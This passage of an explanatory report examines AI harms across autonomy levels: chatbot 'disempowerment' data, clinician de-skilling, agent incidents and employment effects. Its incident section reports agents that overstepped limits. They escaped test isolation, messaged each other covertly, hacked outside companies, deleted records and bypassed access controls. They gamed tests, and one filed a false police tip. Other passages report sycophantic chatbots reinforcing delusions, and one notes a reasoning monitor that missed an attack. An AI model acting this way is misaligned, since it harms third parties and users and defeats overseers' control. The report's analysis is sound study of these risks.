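Agents leave a record of their actions, but most of a chatbot's effects happen after the conversation, in what people believe and do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for conversations that could lead to harm, using Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call this danger "disempowerment potential" and illustrate its three kinds with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

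In reality distortion, the AI might lead the person to believe the forest is only degraded scrubland. In value judgment distortion, the person might let the AI decide whether economic needs matter more than the environment. In action distortion, the person knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but submits an AI-written public comment that fails to express that view.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. The total harm from advisory use therefore depends heavily on the number of users.

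Rare events are also difficult to count. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. But if it wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the 0.076%. An earlier screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

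The differences between subjects are much larger. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, it was below 1%. All the conversations took place on the same chatbot, where people mostly ask for information or text and decide for themselves what to do with it. Autonomy is therefore unlikely to explain an at least eightfold difference, and the subject seems to matter greatly in advisory use.

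Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Action distortion, for example, counts only decisions that involve a person's values, which are common in conversations about divorce but rare in those about databases. A programmer who accepts faulty code without reading it is over-trusting the AI but may not appear in these figures, so the low rate for software doesn't mean that programmers check what the AI tells them.

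Differences between topics may partly reflect who discusses them. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, and such users may be more likely to discuss their relationships. However, in an experiment that assigned topics at random, Kirk and colleagues found that people relied more on a chatbot when they discussed personal matters than when they discussed politics. The topic itself therefore probably accounts for some of the difference.

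### When users seek agreement and reward it

Chatbots distorted reality more often by agreeing with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which they rarely did. In some of the worst conversations, the chatbot agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users often returned with a more elaborate version of the story, and the chatbot agreed again. These exchanges could run to 50 messages or more, much longer than the conversations in most persuasion experiments.

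Some people then acted on what they had been told. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message the chatbot had written for them, often to a partner or relative. One commented, "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

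In the action distortion cases, users sent the messages themselves, but the chatbot had chosen the words and sometimes the timing. Many users asked for the next instruction as soon as they had followed the last. These cases count as advisory use, although in practice the person was carrying out the chatbot's plan. They weaken the argument that advice is safer because a person makes the final decision.

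In a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values.

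Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training could make disempowering replies more common. They used a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies during training, and 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often disempowering ones appeared. The preference model was less harmful than raw user ratings might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either.

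In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the trend. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the increase continued over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to report, leaving a larger share of personal conversations among those rated. The product was a chatbot throughout, so the rise doesn't fit the simple account that more harm requires more autonomy.

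Sharma and colleagues worry that many small losses of this kind could contribute to the gradual disempowerment of humanity. But their study and the autonomy study both rely on one company's data and on that company's models to classify it. Other chatbots may attract different users and respond to them differently. Outside researchers have begun to get some access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups designed their own studies and analyzed the results, although Anthropic still collected the data.

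### Doctors without their AI assistant

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. People who can no longer navigate by the stars, for instance, are no worse off if they have GPS. De-skilling matters more when people still need to work without the machine or check what it does, as doctors do.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that helps detect these growths. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the centers then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or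 without the AI.

The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Scimex, a science news service, quotes a commentary that called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of de-skilling.

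The main weakness is the before-and-after design. Random assignment began only after the AI was introduced. It prevented doctors from choosing which patients were examined with the AI, but it didn't make the later patients similar to the earlier ones. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma detected, so even a modest change in patients' ages could affect the results. Adjusting for age and sex helps, but other differences, such as why patients needed a colonoscopy, could remain. The doctors' workload may also have changed. A comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI would have shown whether detection fell for other reasons.

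Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The study lasted from September 2021 to March 2022, and abilities built up over thousands of examinations would be unlikely to fade within a few months. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. That would be closer to the complacency of people who supervise machines, and might be easier to reverse.

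*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Shen and Tamkin's randomized experiment on programmers who learned with AI had a stronger design than the Polish study, but it tested beginners for about an hour, while the Polish doctors were experts doing their ordinary work. The detection AI leaves the examination and every decision to the doctor, so it is a tool or at most a consultant. If it did cause the decline, de-skilling can begin at the low level of autonomy where Morris and colleagues place that risk. To find out whether more autonomous systems make de-skilling worse, researchers would need a longer trial that assigned doctors to different systems, or to none, and then tested all of them without AI.

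## Incident reports from advisory and agentic systems

Serious harm from AI is too rare to study well in a sample of conversations or tool calls, so most of what we know about it comes from lawsuits, news reports and company disclosures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. The deaths that families have blamed on language models, however, involve chatbots that exchanged messages with users and took no other actions.

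### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was online. OpenAI had also given them weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do.

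According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the internal service to reach the internet and leave each other messages, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that helped investigate, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

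The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had found the correct answer days earlier by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how agents got their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so continuing the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service, but the people who handled the crash didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that its systems had been broken into. OpenAI's monitoring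 raised an alarm three days later, and the investigation that followed connected OpenAI's agents to the attack.

### More than 100 notifications

OpenAI then began to search its records for other cases, working backward month by month. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

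A notification doesn't always mean a break-in, because OpenAI also notifies organizations when it can't tell whether they meant the information to be public (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The agents had bypassed access restrictions, used login details that other people had left exposed, inserted commands into websites and turned public pages into message boards.

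In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got around restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. Agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. When a moderator started to delete their pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

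Some of the harm fell on OpenAI's own users. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports 53 known cases in which agents posted users' images on image-hosting sites, though the links weren't publicly listed. Most of the other damage seems to have been minor, such as unwanted edits that volunteers had to remove. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe case the company has found.

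### Claude's hacking tests and the false murder tip

Anthropic found four incidents in its own hacking tests, which were all built by the same outside company. The Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run.

Anthropic reports incidents involving four of its models. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task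 and couldn't.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a series of less serious cases. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but didn't cover forms in general.

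One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as a witness who remembered seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

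The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for the delay.

A chatbot without tools could have written the same false statement, but a person would have had to send it. This case also didn't require an especially capable model, since almost any model that can use a browser can fill in a form. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, took exceptional hacking skill.

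In other cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, or got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withheld the agencies' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and intends to restore it only after confirming that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

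### Deaths and delusions after conversations with chatbots

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), his mother alleged that the chatbot had made him emotionally dependent on it and contributed to his death. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

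The parents of a 16-year-old in California brought *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, and replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have given many good replies and some disastrous ones over months of conversation.

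Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has acknowledged outside court that its safeguards can become less reliable during long interactions. That makes the parents' account more plausible, but it doesn't establish what caused any particular death.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concern suicides, and the other three delusions and other psychological harm. One plaintiff, a Canadian named Allan Brooks, spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing with ChatGPT what he believed was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His case is unusually well documented because he gave the transcript to *The New York Times*. The transcript shows that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and the chatbot kept reassuring him.

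Brooks gave up the belief after he described his theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly wrong. But when the newspaper gave Gemini and Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, they encouraged the theory much as ChatGPT had. The long history of agreement in the conversation seems to have mattered more than which company's chatbot he used, and all three chatbots had the same low level of autonomy.

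In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. In conversations he had posted online, ChatGPT agreed with his suspicions that people were plotting against him. His mother's estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his delusions and directed them at her. The posted conversations do not establish that he would have acted differently without it.

A list of such deaths also can't show whether chatbots caused them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide whatever a chatbot told them. Chatbots may also have persuaded others to get help, but those cases rarely lead to a lawsuit or a news story.

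### Severity, reversibility and victims

| Case | AI's role | Who was harmed | Harm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in Florida and California | Adviser or companion | The user | Death; the chatbot's contribution is disputed or undecided | No |
| Connecticut killing | Adviser | The user and his mother | Two deaths; the chatbot's contribution is disputed | No |
| Allan Brooks | Adviser | The user | Three weeks of delusion | Partly |
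| Hugging Face | Agent | Another company | Exposure of private data and login details | Logins can be replaced, but copied data can't be recalled |
| Opus 4.7 hacking test | Agent | Another company and its users | Bulk download of data; deletion of records | Records only if the company had a copy |
| Philadelphia tip | Agent | The police | A false statement in police records | Yes |

So far, advisory systems have been linked to far worse harm than agents, so severity has not simply risen with autonomy. However, the AI's share of the responsibility is uncertain in the advisory cases, while the cause is much clearer in the agentic cases because logs record exactly what the agent did.

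An attacker with criminal aims could have done far worse with the access the agents gained at Hugging Face. The police might have questioned an innocent person if the false tip had been more specific and had avoided the spam filter. These near misses suggest that the worst possible harm is greater in agentic use, even if the worst recorded harm is no greater.

The clearest difference is that advisory systems mostly harm the person who talks to them, while these agents mostly harmed organizations that had never agreed to deal with them. Two exceptions are the Connecticut killing and OpenAI's agents posting users' images.

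### Whether "rogue" is the right word

News reports often call these agents "rogue", which draws attention away from the developers who decided what the agents could reach and which safeguards to switch off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem is poorly controlled test environments, not escaping models. In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Anthropic believes that none of its four hacking incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned.

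Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues instead that a misaligned AI went rogue and that attempts to play this down miss the point, though it accepts that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved toward this position. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later attributed it to misalignment. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about possible harm.

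Anthropic based this partly on re-running the incidents from partway through with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real did little to stop Mythos 5 until it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

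The harm required both the developers' mistakes and the models' behavior. If either company had isolated its tests properly, the same models would have misbehaved without hurting anyone outside. The faulty isolation would have caused little more than embarrassment if the models had stopped when they encountered a real system.

Autonomy played a more limited part. The agents ran without close supervision, so nobody stopped them for hours or days. But most of the other agents in the same tests didn't attack anyone, though they weren't closely supervised either. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that attacked differed from the rest partly in the difficulty of their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task, no acceptable way to give up and plenty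 of time seems much more dangerous than an equally autonomous agent with a task it can do.

Having a person approve every action would have been slow in runs of up to 34 hours, so automated checks may be more practical. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

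The objection to "rogue" also applies to chatbots, because developers decide how readily a chatbot agrees with its user, what it remembers and whether it ever ends a conversation. A lower autonomy level wouldn't have helped in any of the advisory cases, because those chatbots could only talk.

### What incident counts can't show

Two public databases track AI incidents, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database groups news stories and company statements about Hugging Face under a single incident. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that cover the attack:

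- the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from July 21
- the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), from July 31
- the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from August 23

The August entry, which has an AI-generated summary, also combines the attack with separate incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The monitor includes laboratory findings too, such as the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), which is about simulations that harmed nobody. Counting the entries would therefore overstate how often agents cause harm.

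Disclosure is also uneven. OpenAI didn't announce the German wiki incident until outside researchers published it, because it considered the case similar to ones it had already described. In a public post covered by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to cover in research publications. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found more activity, including about 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. It also reports that the independent review of the Hugging Face attack covered only about a week, on terms that OpenAI set.

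The number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look for them. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and expects to notify more organizations. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four hacking incidents. A developer that never searches its logs will appear to have had no incidents. Surveys by security vendors are no substitute for these searches, because each respondent decides what counts as an incident and the vendor profits from alarming results.

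Harms from advisory systems are harder to find in logs. An agent's log records an unauthorized action directly, but a chatbot's log ends when the user closes the conversation and does not show what the user did next. Families usually learn what a chatbot told someone only if they can open the account, and in most of the known cases, somebody then went to court or to a journalist.

A rising count of incidents wouldn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous, because people are using many more of them. A meaningful rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents at work or hours of use, and outsiders rarely have one. The choice of denominator can also change the rate greatly. The three hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the roughly 141,000 hacking-test transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet.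 A fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, but most of those agents may never have had the chance to attack an outside system.

The attack on Hugging Face is a single incident in the AI Incident Database, although it involved about 700 agents, or very roughly 1% to 4% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The false murder tip, which involved one agent and one form, would also count as one incident.

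## Employment data and the link between autonomy and job loss

Morris and colleagues place mass labor displacement at Level 4, where the AI drives the work and a person guides it or handles subtasks. This seems reasonable, because a worker is still needed when AI helps with a task but not when it does the whole task. If so, jobs should disappear mainly where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. Economists have found some evidence of this pattern among young workers in payroll records.

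### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. They first published their findings in August 2025 and revised them a year later with data up to June 2026. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model.

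Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew about 4%, so mass displacement has not happened.

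"Displacement" is also a slightly misleading word for what happened to the young workers. Employers hired fewer of them into exposed occupations, but those already employed there did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which employment of people under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% without a rise in unemployment among them. Fewer junior jobs also mean fewer chances to learn at work, even for people who never use AI.

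### Replacing work or helping with it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two uses of AI with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches the requests people make to Claude with the tasks of each occupation. Claude also classifies the requests as automating (doing the work in a person's place), complementary (helping a person do it) or neither. For example, a request for a finished translation would probably count as automating, and a request for comments on the user's own translation as complementary. Each occupation gets one score for the share of its requests that are automating and another for the share that are complementary.

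The table shows how employment from November 2022 to June 2026 differed between occupations one standard deviation apart on each score, after adjusting for the other score and for how much people used Claude for the occupation's tasks.

| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | No clear difference |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | No clear difference |
| 41–49 | No clear difference | +2.4% |
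| 50 and over | No clear difference | +1.5% (borderline) |

This is the most direct support for the idea that jobs are lost when AI replaces workers but not when it assists them. The result for automation is more robust than the result for assistance. With newer data from the Index, the automation result is still −8.4% for the youngest workers, but a simple comparison of occupations by complementary use gives mixed results.

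The scores describe how Claude's users approach an occupation's tasks, wherever those users work. They don't show whether the employers that hired fewer young people used AI, or how they used it. Occupations whose tasks are easy to hand over to a chatbot may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

Automating use also doesn't require a high level of autonomy. The figures in the table rely on data from Claude's consumer app, where a user who asks for a finished report still decides whether to use it. On Morris and colleagues' scale, such use is mostly Level 2, with AI as a consultant. If these requests reduced hiring, AI was replacing workers two levels below where the table first lists this harm.

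Freelance writing is an earlier example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. ChatGPT was then a chatbot that produced text on request, which was enough to replace a writer for a client who needed a product description.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

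Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. According to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, other researchers have found a similar slowdown in hiring in the US and the UK, but it began in 2022, which is early for an effect of ChatGPT.

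The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto-Millet raised the interest-rate explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. In their August revision, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the figure only slightly, to 17.8. But the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

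Over-hiring explains part of the recent fall in employment in exposed occupations. These occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed that gain. The reversal was complete by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

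Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the 18-point gap to 9 points, which was only borderline significant. In a second sample, the gap fell to 6 points and was no longer significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may have hurt them because it is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

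The size of the gap is also doubtful because ADP's data come from its own customers and overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, a Census Bureau paper by Lee Tucker, based on administrative records, shows a broadly consistent pattern by age and industry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also acknowledge that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

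The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, one from Denmark and one from the United States, that found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. These results are compatible with the payroll findings, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

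Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and workers who leave and aren't replaced, so it misses the main effect in the payroll data. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

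The count could also be too high in places, because companies choose which reason to give. Some may cut jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoffs, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable or autonomous over the summer, so something else must explain the drop, and the stated reasons should be read with caution.

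Goldman finds signs that AI has weakened employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI also have weaker payroll growth. Goldman's August report described the impact as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centers employs 319,000 more people than if it had followed its normal trend since 2022, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

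Older workers may fare worse after losing a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. The payroll data measure who is employed, not how people fare after a layoff, so they are consistent with this finding.

Goldman expects larger job losses later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, the lack of large job losses in 2026 is weak evidence that AI can't replace workers. Layoffs in the next recession would also be difficult to link to a level of AI autonomy, because their timing would depend on the economy as well as on what AI could do by then.

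### What agents can do unaided

Payroll data don't show whether an AI could have done the missing workers' jobs by itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could complete 240 real projects by itself, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

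An agent receives a client's brief and files and must produce the finished work without help. Three human evaluators compare the result with a professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were basic, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

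The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached a score of 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center also improved the harness for its 2026 tests. It gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticized the work until it was good enough or the money ran out.

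The agents worked from brief to finished product without human involvement in both 2025 and 2026, so the roughly sixteenfold rise came from better models and harnesses, not from greater autonomy. Even a highly autonomous agent threatens few jobs if it fails 97% of its projects.

The scores also make it unlikely that unaided agents caused most of the gap among young workers. The gap was already 15% in July 2025, and three months later the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. By June 2026, the gap had grown to 19%. Programming may be an exception, because agents were already better at it than at most other freelance work.

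### Why a project is not a job

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Such projects are common in remote work and hard to hand over to AI, so a success rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that 41.3% of freelancers will lose their work.

Clients also don't know in advance which projects the agent will get right. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a person whenever it fails. This saves money only if

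cost of the agent + cost of checking its work < success rate × price of the professional

For the median project, priced at $200, the break-even cost of trying an agent first was $5 in October 2025 and is about $83 with Fable 5.2. For a project at the average price of $633, it is about $261. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so trying an agent first could lose money on a typical small project and save money on a large one. These break-even figures assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

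Checking an AI's work can also be difficult. The Center built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't match its crude 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the mismatch.

Jobs also involve more than self-contained projects. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, which require finding the relevant context as well as doing the work. The best two models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

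Finally, employers have to adopt the technology. Census Bureau figures in Goldman's December analysis show that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, and that 28.2% expect to within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures overstate the use of agents, because a business that drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user.

The success rate can also understate the threat to jobs. An agent that gets most of a project right fails the test, but it may let a freelancer finish the project in half the time.

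### What workers want and what experts think feasible

Companies can partly choose whether to replace workers or assist them. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 of their tasks, and asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. Their five-level scale grades human involvement, so higher levels mean less autonomy for the agent. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, at H3 the human and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

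Workers leaned toward full automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks where they feared for their jobs. Their preferences correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' views of what agents could do.

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than experts considered necessary. Experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. The experts gave these ratings in early 2025 and would probably place more occupations at H1 now.

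Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but describe the answers as the level of involvement workers desire. Some workers may have chosen H3 because they doubted that AI could do the work alone, and they might change their answer as agents improve.

Workers' preferences don't determine what employers do. A worker who hands tedious tasks to AI may hope to spend the time on better ones, but the employer may decide it needs fewer workers.

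### How assistance can cut jobs

If an assistant lets each worker produce 25% more, four people can do the work of five. Whether the fifth person loses a job depends on demand, because cheaper work may attract more customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can therefore raise or lower employment.

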